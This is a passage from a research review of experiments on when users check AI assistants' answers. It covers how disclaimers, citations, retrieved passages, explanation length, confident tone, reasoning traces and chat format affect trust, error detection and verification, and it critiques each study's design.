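Hedges help most when they appear where the assistant is wrong, but language models often fail to place them there. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that models' wording is often overconfident. Kim and colleagues cite research in which the confidence and doubt that models expressed matched their accuracy poorly. Steyvers and colleagues have tested wording that matches a model's own confidence.

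### Standing notices

Many assistants also display a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check their answers. Unlike a hedge, this notice appears beside every answer, so it can't help users decide which ones to check, though it may make them more cautious in general.

In the cost-benefit theory, a notice raises *p*, the user's estimate of the chance of error, for every answer. Suppose a user checks any answer with *p* above 6.25%, and the notice raises *p* by two percentage points. The user would then start checking answers they had given a 4.25% to 6.25% chance of being wrong, and would treat all other answers as before. The extra checks find errors only if some of those answers are wrong.

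There is little direct evidence on how disclaimers affect checking. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Luise Metzger and colleagues, which found that disclaimers about a language model's limits can reduce excessive trust. But people who trust an assistant less may not check its answers more. They may instead use it less, or feel more doubtful but still accept its answers.

Villavicencio and colleagues also point out that users often accept wrong answers even though major platforms display these warnings. The notices therefore don't prevent overreliance, but they may still reduce it, because people might check even less without them. To measure this effect, an experiment would need to show the same answers with and without a notice and record how often people check them elsewhere. It should also run for several weeks, because people may stop noticing a message that never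 changes.

A notice may add little for people who already know that assistants make mistakes. In the display experiment, people who had seen no uncertainty information still gave assistants' mistakes as a reason for checking. Help deciding which answers to check may be more useful to these people than another reminder that some answers are wrong.

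## Experiments on citations and links

A citation, unlike a standing notice, applies to one answer and gives the user somewhere to check it. A link makes checking easier, but users can also take it as a sign that the answer already rests on evidence and see no need to open the page.

In the cost-benefit theory, a link makes people more inclined to check an answer if it cuts the cost of checking by a larger percentage than it cuts their estimate of the chance of error. In the train example, the link cut the cost by 60%, so it would encourage checking if it cut that estimate by less than 60%.

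The badge effect works on people who never open the cited page, so it doesn't depend on what the page contains. Researchers can therefore test for it by attaching citations unrelated to the answer.

### Random and broken citations

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each type ten questions of their own into a website. Participants received short answers from ChatGPT and rated their trust in each one from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were bare numbers, and participants saw a web address only when they moved the mouse over its number. For 110 of the people who saw citations, the addresses came from a Google search on the answer. For the other 87, the researchers picked addresses at random from those found for other people's questions.

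Citations raised participants' trust in answers even when the citations were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Judging by the published test statistic, the number of citations (none, one or five) explained only about 0.7% of the variation in trust ratings. The test treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave ten of them, so the result looks more certain than it is.

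Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a similar effect in a much larger experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent American adults. Participants read AI-generated answers from Google's search page on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and vaccines. Reference links raised trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and broken or invented links did so as much as valid ones.

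The links significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers on the other six topics. They also had a larger effect on people with less education and on people who had not worked in technology.

Invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones, so most of the increase can't have come from what people found when they opened the links. But people who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none. Links may therefore lead some people to look further and reassure others who don't.

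### Why people who check report less trust

Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever a participant moved the mouse over a citation. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people did it at least once. Moving the mouse over a citation revealed only a web address, so this was a very light check, and some of the movements may have been accidental. People whose answers had five citations checked more often than people whose answers had one, but they also had more citation numbers for the mouse to pass over.

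Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. They chose which answers to check, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust. Someone who already doubts an answer is more likely both to look at its source and to give it a low rating. Ding and colleagues interpret the result this way, using a theory in which trusting someone means no longer monitoring them. But finding an irrelevant address could also have led a participant to lower their rating.

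The random citations provide some evidence that this second explanation is partly right. A random citation looked the same as a relevant one until the participant moved the mouse over it, and participants received one kind or the other at random. If they trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, the most likely reason is that some of them saw the addresses. When people checked random citations, their ratings averaged 7.55, close to the average of 7.73 for answers with no citations. Random citations may therefore stop increasing trust once someone checks them. But this comparison relies on a small number of answers that people chose to check.

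Li and Aral found what looks like the opposite pattern, in which people with more trust in the AI answers spent less time on them but clicked more. But people whose answers had no reference links also clicked, so the count must include clicks on things other than sources. People may also open a source because they like an answer and want to read more. A click is therefore a poor sign of doubt unless researchers know why the person made it.

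### Asking ChatGPT for sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports two studies of how people use sources. In the first, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud on a video call as they each used ChatGPT to answer three questions. The questions covered general facts, health or law, and mathematics. Participants could open any sources ChatGPT gave them, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

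ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 attempts, and participants agreed with it in 9 of those. Their confidence in these wrong answers averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 they reported when they agreed with a right one.

ChatGPT often gave no sources unless participants asked for them, and few did, so sources appeared in only 17 of the 48 attempts. The researchers then had participants answer the same questions again and showed them examples of follow-up messages, including a request for sources. This time sources appeared in 30 of 47 attempts. Some people may therefore not ask for sources because they don't think of it, rather than because they consider it a waste of effort. But participants may also have taken the examples as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

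Across both rounds, participants checked the sources in 64% of the attempts that included them. In 11 attempts, they gave the right answer although ChatGPT had got it wrong, and in 7 of these they had checked a source. One question was how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first, then noticed the mistake after checking the sources.

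In the second round, participants gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 attempts, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Some said they felt surer because they had seen or checked sources, or because ChatGPT had repeated itself. Others felt less sure when a link was broken or led to a page without the relevant information.

### Sources and explanations in a controlled experiment

The second study was an experiment in which 308 people answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional assistant called Theta. The response was right or wrong, with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. The researchers randomly matched the combinations to the questions,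 so some participants saw a right answer to a given question and others saw a wrong one.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with Theta** | | | | |
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| **Opened a source** | | | | |
| Theta right | — | — | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Theta wrong | — | — | 27.9% | 22.1% |
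| **Wrote a follow-up question** | | | | |
| Theta right | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| Theta wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible.

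People opened sources no more often for wrong answers than for right ones. Sources still reduced agreement with wrong answers, by 10 percentage points without an explanation and by 6 with one. Agreement with right answers rose slightly but not significantly, though the effects on right and wrong answers differed significantly.

Sources can help in this way even if people don't check selectively, because a good source supports a right answer and contradicts a wrong one. The table below gives the share of correct final answers by what people did with the sources.

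| | No sources | Sources, none opened | Sources, at least one opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
| Theta wrong | 19.5% | 24.2% | 37.0% |

Participants chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways. But participants' comments suggest that the sources themselves helped. Forty-five people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the links.

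When Theta was wrong and people opened a source, 63% of their final answers were still wrong, although the researchers had found the sources relevant and mostly accurate. People opened a source for about 25% of the wrong answers that came with sources, so they both checked and corrected only about 9% of those answers. Participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't, so some may have looked at the page without finding the relevant passage.

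About three-quarters of the participants behaved the same way every time they could open a source. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one and 45 always opened at least one, while the other 74 opened sources for only some answers. The browser-log experiment found a similar split, but its six answers were very alike. In this experiment, some answers had a full explanation and others were a single sentence, so the result is better evidence that habits matter. However, all the questions were trivia with nothing at stake.

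### Explanations and follow-up questions

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, and they made people more confident. When Theta was right and gave no sources, an explanation raised confidence from 4.55 to 5.26 out of 7. People opened sources slightly less often when they had an explanation, but this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.086).

The effect on follow-up questions was clearer. Participants could write a question they would like to ask Theta, although they never received a reply. When Theta gave no sources, an explanation reduced the share who wrote a question by 43 percentage points if Theta was right and by 38 points if it was wrong, so explanations satisfied people almost equally well in both cases.

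Sources without an explanation also reduced follow-up questions, by 37 points for right answers but 18 for wrong ones. Some people who opened the links probably found that they conflicted with the answer and still had something to ask. People may also ask follow-up questions just to learn more about the topic. But the figures suggest that an explanation can replace a check within the conversation whether or not the explanation is correct, while good sources do so more often when the answer is right.

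Missing sources also influenced people. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it gave no links, and one called missing links a "red flag". They could not check those answers, so they treated the missing links as evidence that the answers were wrong. Someone who does this will reject right answers that have no links and may accept wrong answers that have them.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

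A user can sometimes find an error without checking another source. In the think-aloud study, one participant read in ChatGPT's output that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo, and also that each city had hosted them twice. Participants who noticed such contradictions often asked more questions. One saw the date ChatGPT gave for Tesla's first car change from 2008 to 2006 and sent three more rounds of messages to verify individual facts, which led to the right answer.

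In the experiment, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the explanation about Brazil, the AI answered "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for the country and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two-thirds. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

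These contradictions occurred naturally in the explanations for just three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves. People accepted more than two-thirds of these answers, even though the explanations were short and required no specialist knowledge.

Contradictions did not significantly change how often people opened sources. People who noticed one may have felt they already had enough reason to reject the answer.

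### Looking at links and opening them

People in the think-aloud study checked sources more often than people in the online experiment (64% compared with 26%), probably in part because a researcher was watching. In the experiment, the links were always in plain view, as a list of addresses below the answer. Real assistants present sources in other ways, such as numbers within the text, buttons, sidebars and previews that appear on hover.

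*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* compared nine chatbots as they were in July 2025. Twelve undergraduates used each chatbot and judged the accuracy of its answers. The researchers gave them no instructions about references. Participants used ChatGPT's references most, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. With the other chatbots, too, they hovered over references more often than they clicked on them.

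These rates are low for people whose task was to judge accuracy, but they are rough estimates because the study had only 12 students. The study also can't show why results differed between chatbots. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer and DeepSeek gave 2.1, and the chatbots also differed in their layout and in the answers themselves. Average reference quality ranged from 11.65 for Tencent's Hunyuan to 15.48 for ChatGPT, on a 20-point scale covering qualities such as relevance, accuracy and how up to date a source was. Participants were mostly satisfied even with chatbots whose references scored poorly.

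He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested layout more directly by randomly varying how a search assistant displayed its sources. Their 394 participants saw the sources in an expandable list, in cards that appeared on hover, in a list below the answer or in a sidebar next to the relevant text. The more visible designs led to much more hovering, but people seldom clicked on the sources in any design.

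Users may rely on a preview instead of clicking a link. If hovering over the link shows the page's title, they can see whether the source is on the right topic without opening it. The title can reveal that a citation is random, but it will rarely show that a relevant page contradicts the answer.

He and Liu also found that only the sidebar moved people's opinions further towards agreement. Displaying sources prominently may therefore make an answer more persuasive even when few people read them.

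### Putting the evidence beside the answer

An assistant can show the evidence itself so that users don't have to click a link to see it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Catch Me if You Search* with 560 people, who each rated the accuracy of nine answers on a five-point scale. One question was what happens if you swallow gum. The correct answer was that it normally passes through the body. One answer had a minor error, the added claim that gum often causes blockages that need medical attention, and another had a major error, the claim that gum wraps itself around the internal organs and causes laughter.

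One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a fixed set of screenshots of the top three Google results beside each answer. A third had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of what they found. The query was already in the search box, but they could change it. The table gives the average accuracy ratings.

| | Right answer | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
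| Fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

People rated false answers as less accurate when they were given fixed search results or searched for themselves. The gap in accuracy ratings between right answers and those with minor errors was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 when people searched. The researchers chose at random who would search, so this comparison avoids the problem in the study by Ding and colleagues. Checking can make people surer of true answers as well as more doubtful of false ones.

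The fixed results reduced belief in errors as much as a self-directed search did, but they did not make right answers seem more accurate. Nahar and colleagues ruled out a difference in the search results as the explanation, because about 91% of the results contained a correct answer in both groups. They suggest that people are suspicious when an AI presents evidence for its own answers. However, the difference between the groups was only 0.17 points and barely significant, so the experiment needs repeating.

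The experiment doesn't show when people choose to check, because the second group was given search results and the third had to search. The results also didn't expose every error. People who had them still rated answers with minor errors about 3.4 out of 5. They also thought less of the assistant overall, which gives developers a commercial reason not to make checking too easy.

### Retrieved passages and AI verdicts

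Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that the form of the evidence also matters. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. For each answer, one group could open the full article, another could open the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third could open an AI-written explanation of whether the answer was correct.

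The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
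| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different mistakes. People who saw the AI explanation accepted most of the wrong answers, while people who saw retrieved passages caught about four-fifths of them but also rejected more correct answers. Irons and colleagues confirmed that people who saw the AI explanation were significantly worse at detecting errors than either of the other groups.

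The explanation group's high acceptance rate could make AI explanations look more helpful than they are. Suppose people behaved the same way with 1,000 answers, of which only 50 were wrong. Those with the AI explanation would make 48 mistakes, accepting 30 wrong answers and rejecting 18 right ones. Those with retrieved passages would make 161 mistakes but accept only 10 wrong answers. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose the AI explanation, even though people using it would accept three times as many wrong answers.

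This result is partly due to how the researchers produced the explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they used the same model that had generated the answers. They instructed it to justify the answer it received, although it sometimes produced an argument against a wrong answer. With an AI that assessed each answer neutrally, fewer errors might go unnoticed. Still, participants had little way to tell a real check from a justification, and they trusted the explanations about as much as other groups trusted the article or its passages.

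The AI explanations did the most harm when an answer combined several pieces of information, such as a list of threats to an animal. For simple answers, such as the location of a study, all three groups were about equally accurate. Short passages may leave out information that a longer answer depends on, and people given passages tended to reject such answers.

These results show how well checks work rather than how often people make them. The participants' whole task was to judge the answers, and Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had opened too little of the help. In ordinary use, some people would ignore the button, and the quickest kind of help might attract the most users. It could then expose more errors overall, even if it exposed fewer per check.

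Other aids point to the parts of an answer that need checking. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues found in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025) that colour-coded highlighting helped people detect errors in an AI search tool's answers. In Li and Aral's experiment, however, highlighting the AI's uncertainty reduced trust, clicks and the time people spent on the answer. People may discount an answer marked as uncertain instead of investigating it.

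### When a link leads to a check and when it replaces one

An experiment can detect the badge effect on checking only if people are free to check in other ways, because a link can only replace a check that the user would otherwise have made. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked people not to search the web, so participants without links had no permitted external check, and adding links could only increase external checking. Ding and colleagues measured trust and mouse movements, and Li and Aral measured trust, clicks and time. None of these researchers recorded whether links made people less likely to run their own searches.

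This matters because searching the web and opening a cited page may not expose errors equally often. Suppose an assistant gives 200 wrong answers without links. Users search the web for 40 of them, and 80% of those searches reveal the error, so they catch 32 errors. The assistant then adds links, and users open a link for 50 of the wrong answers and search for another 10. If opening a link reveals the error 37% of the time, roughly the success rate in the experiment with Theta, and searches still reveal it 80% of the time, users catch about 27 errors, fewer than before, even though they check 20 more answers.

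If an assistant took its mistake from the page it cites, opening the page will seem to confirm the mistake. But a link to an official timetable or a court's own database could expose an error more reliably than a general search. The links in the experiment with Theta were better than some that real assistants provide, but people had to find the relevant passage themselves.

The evidence suggests that links prompt people to check an answer mainly when they already tend to open sources or doubt the answer. For other users, links may do little except raise trust, and broken links can raise it as much as working ones. When people browsed freely in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, even those who checked the answers mostly ignored the chatbot's links and found their own pages.

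Showing the relevant passage beside the answer relies less on users' habits, because they see the evidence without opening a page. Fixed search results and retrieved passages both helped people reject false answers, whereas an AI verdict gave them a conclusion to accept. Such passages might also stop people from looking further. To test this, researchers could show people the same right and wrong answers with either no source, a link or a quoted passage, let them browse freely, and record every external check.

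## Experiments on length, explanation and polish

Assistants usually explain their answers, and an explanation can make an answer seem sound without adding outside evidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how confident such explanations make people. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from one of three language models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

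The researchers compared these estimates with each model's own confidence, which participants couldn't see. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For a trivia question, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

Steyvers described the result to UC Irvine (2025), his university, as a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know". He and his colleagues divide it into two gaps. One is the calibration gap. People's confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence can both differ from its actual accuracy, and the calibration gap is how much larger the error is for people. If people give a set of answers a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are right, their estimates are off by 30 percentage points.

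The discrimination gap is how much worse people are than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones. This ability is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment, in which the wording of the explanations matched the model's confidence.

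| | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average calibration error (points)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| **Right answer scored above a wrong one** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.1% | 58.9% | 69.4% |
| PaLM2 | 74.6% | 60.2% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 59.3% | 68.9% |

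With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because the researchers included many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the selected trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would therefore have been overconfident.

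### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations at three levels of stated confidence and three lengths. The models wrote the long explanations with no instruction about length, and these had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. For the short ones, the researchers told the models to use as few words as possible, and the median was 24 to 34. The third kind had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was of it. The answer stayed the same at every length, so the extra words couldn't make it more accurate.

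People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. Steyvers and colleagues show the size of these differences only in a chart, but they report that the data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently as if they didn't. For short explanations compared with none, the figure was over 100.

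Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people took length itself as a sign of accuracy. But the longer explanations gave more reasons, so people may have responded to the extra argument rather than the number of words.

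Another experiment found no effect of extra length. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people predicted whether job candidates would be hired. They decided alone, then saw an AI recommendation and decided again. The AI showed no reasoning, one line of reasoning, or three that all led to the same recommendation.

At first, people's final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time without reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. Participants then received extra information about each candidate and learned that the AI didn't have it. Agreement fell to 77.3% without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The extra information raised accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 points for those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0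 points for those who saw extensive reasoning. Showing reasoning therefore made people too reluctant to overrule the AI, but tripling the amount of reasoning made no clear difference to agreement.

The two experiments may be compatible, because the short explanations Steyvers and colleagues used were often a single sentence, while the brief version in the hiring experiment already gave a complete argument. Length may matter only until an answer seems properly justified. People could also become more confident without changing their decision, which a measure of agreement would miss.

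Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, suggest that people catch errors best in medium-length answers. They asked 24 people to judge AI answers to 15 reasoning questions. People had an estimated 54% chance of noticing a wrong answer if it was medium-length, 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. However, each question had an answer of only one length, and only seven answers were wrong. Each length group therefore contained about two wrong answers, and the differences may reflect how hard those particular errors were to spot rather than the length of the answers.

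### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also used their second experiment to estimate what would happen if a model's wording reflected its confidence. For GPT-3.5, they assigned the wording "not sure" to answers with a model confidence of 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" to those above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" to those above 75%. They then kept only the ratings for which the wording a participant saw happened to fit this rule, since no participant had seen a full set of explanations chosen by it.

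For GPT-3.5, this reduced the calibration gap from 16.0 to 4.6 points and the discrimination gap from 16.2 to 5.7. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, so the improvement might be smaller with new users. But even averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, people's calibration error was 20.3 points, compared with 26.4 with default explanations.

The matched explanations differed in content as well as tone, because the researchers produced the hedged ones by asking the model to explain why it wasn't sure, and it gave reasons for doubt. One short hedged explanation, for a question about colliding carts, ended by naming a different option as correct. In a third experiment, with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound either more or less sure. The results were similar, which makes it more likely that the tone itself had an effect.

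Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve the answers people gave on the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing which answers were doubtful would have been more useful if people could have looked up the correct ones.

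### From rated confidence to checking

These results show what makes people more confident in an answer, not what makes them check it less. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers. To conclude that long explanations reduce checking, researchers would also have to show that the added confidence stops people from checking answers they would otherwise have checked. For example, a user who checks any answer they think has more than a 6.25% chance of being wrong will still check if a longer explanation raises their confidence from 70% to 80%.

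Confidence can also rise without a clear change in checking, as it did with the explanations that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that the reverse can happen too. In the study, 800 people each read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Some explanations left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. The researchers varied the tone by substituting words, using "might" and "seems" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" in the confident one. They checked that these edits didn't introduce other differences, such as in length.

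| Tone | Said there was an error | Agreement with the judgement (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, although their agreement and trust hardly changed. Part of the drop could be in false alarms, because the reporting rates appear to include explanations with no error. They are well below the average of about 58% for flawed explanations alone. But the effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that people did overlook some real errors. Missing steps were also the hardest errors to notice. Only 39% of people reported them, compared with 69% for contradictions and 66% for invented details.

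This is some of the best evidence that a confident tone reduces scrutiny, but the researchers asked every participant whether the explanation contained an error, whereas users ordinarily have to decide for themselves whether to look for one. The participants were also judging moral questions, for which there is often no source to consult.

No experiment appears to have varied the length, formatting or prose quality of an answer and recorded whether people searched the web or opened sources. The closest ones (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues; Villavicencio and colleagues; Li and Aral; He and Liu) logged clicks but varied explanations, uncertainty displays or sources. He and Liu also timed how long people spent writing messages to the assistant. The group shown no sources spent longer on this than most of the groups shown sources in different layouts, perhaps because they had to get more of their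 information from the conversation.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers check factual claims with help from a language model or a search engine. People relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that the model's explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the retrieved passages. This fits the later finding by Irons and colleagues that AI verdicts led people to accept more wrong answers than passages did.

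Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow. Of these answers, 52% contained incorrect information and 77% were wordy. Participants in a user study overlooked the incorrect information 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, because the answers were comprehensive and well written.

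Users of software assistants gave similar reasons. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), most participants followed an assistant's steps without evaluating them, and 14 of 16 assumed one assistant was right because its response was well formatted. Another participant kept trusting ChatGPT after it recommended a "Zigzag" menu option that the software didn't have.

Neither study tested whether people would have caught more errors if the same answers had been badly written. People who can't judge the content of an answer may accept it however it looks, then mention the formatting when a researcher asks why. Researchers would need to give people the same wrong steps in a tidy list and in a rough paragraph to find out whether the presentation makes a difference.

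### Visible reasoning

Many recent models write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some assistants show users the trace or a summary of it. Traces could help people find errors because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they contain self-checks and signs of uncertainty. They could also make an answer look carefully worked out.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared traces with other kinds of explanation. They asked five groups of 25 high-school graduates to judge AI answers to eight science and maths problems, half of which the AI had got wrong. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam and were meant to be too hard for participants to solve.

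| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures don't clearly support this. Compared with the answer alone, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. People who saw the trace made correct judgements as often as people who saw arguments for and against the answer (60.4% in both groups). Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and the increase for wrong ones was four points. Each group judged only about 100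 wrong answers, so chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

Presenting arguments on both sides gave the most promising result, since people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But it could still reduce external checking. The step-by-step display that Villavicencio and colleagues tested also included arguments for and against an answer, and people who saw it opened fewer sources. Palod and colleagues designed their study so that participants couldn't verify the answers, so it can't show whether two-sided arguments would also reduce checking.

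### The same text in different formats

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* reports two experiments that kept the text the same and changed where it seemed to come from. Participants watched or listened to someone else appear to use an information tool. They judged information more credible in a conversation than as static encyclopedic text, partly because the conversation gave them a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of dealing with another person.

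In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), however, people gave texts similar credibility ratings whether they appeared in a ChatGPT interface, on a Wikipedia page or as plain text. A conversation that unfolds on the screen may affect people more than a page that just looks like ChatGPT. *Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that trust in health information also depended on people's previous experience and how usable they found the interface, so the same format may affect people differently.

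The format of a text may affect its credibility more when the text is false. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, people rated true texts as more credible than false ones in every format. Overall, they found a chat with a language model about as credible as an online article, but they found false texts more credible in the chat. If users check answers that seem doubtful, a chat format could lead them to check fewer of the false ones. The study measured credibility rather than checking, so it can't confirm this.

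### Four features that polish combines

A polished answer may be long, easy to read, neatly formatted and confident in tone, and these features could have different effects. The table shows how far experiments on AI answers have tested them separately.

| Feature | Varied alone? | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Not fully, because longer versions also gave more reasons | Rated confidence, agreement |
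| Ease of reading | No | None |
| Formatting | Partly, by showing the same text in different interfaces | Rated credibility |
| Confident tone | Yes, by adding or replacing a few words | Errors reported, agreement, trust, searches and clicks |

Confident tone is the only one of these features whose effect on checking has been measured directly. In the medical experiment, hedges increased reported searches but not clicks. Interface comparisons are weak evidence about the effects of headings, bullet points or bold text, because a chat window differs from an encyclopedia page in many other ways.

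Researchers could vary each feature separately by editing one set of answers. They could lengthen an answer by repeating its points, make it easier to read by using simpler words, or add headings without changing any sentences. If they then let people browse freely, they could see which edits reduced checking and whether the drop was the same for right and wrong answers.

### When polish is a fair cue

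Checking polished answers less can be sensible. If the models that make fewer errors also write better, polish is some evidence that an answer is right.

Suppose a user gets 500 answers from a polished assistant that is right 95% of the time and 500 from a rough one that is right 70% of the time. The user checks 20% of the polished answers and 60% of the rough ones. Because they check polished answers less often, they check 54% of all the wrong answers but 37% of the right ones. Among the polished answers alone, though, they check right and wrong ones equally often.

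The cue fails if the weaker assistant learns to write well without becoming more accurate. The user then checks only 20% of its answers, and the number of errors they miss rises from 80 to 140. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may make a model more convincing without making it more accurate, because developers often train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations.

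There is little evidence on whether a single assistant's right answers are more polished than its wrong ones. The closest comes from Palod and colleagues, who asked participants whether each reasoning trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When participants found the trace helpful, 45% of the answers were wrong, compared with 56% when they didn't (calculated from the published percentages). The quality of a trace may therefore be a weak sign of accuracy, but participants behaved as if it were a strong one. They accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 36% of the others. However, they rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer.

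A better test would collect answers to the same questions from several assistants and have people rate their polish without knowing which were right. If each assistant's right answers were more polished than its wrong ones, polish could help users decide which answers to check. If polish differed only between more and less accurate assistants, it could help users choose an assistant but not decide which of its answers to check. People could still rely on polish too heavily, so researchers would also need to compare how much less often people check polished answers with how much less often those answers are wrong.

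## Records of real conversations and searches

Saved chats and browser logs capture some of people's ordinary use of AI, in which they decide for themselves whether an answer is worth checking. These records cover far more answers than any experiment, but users chose their own questions, and in most of the records nobody assigned the features of the answers at random.

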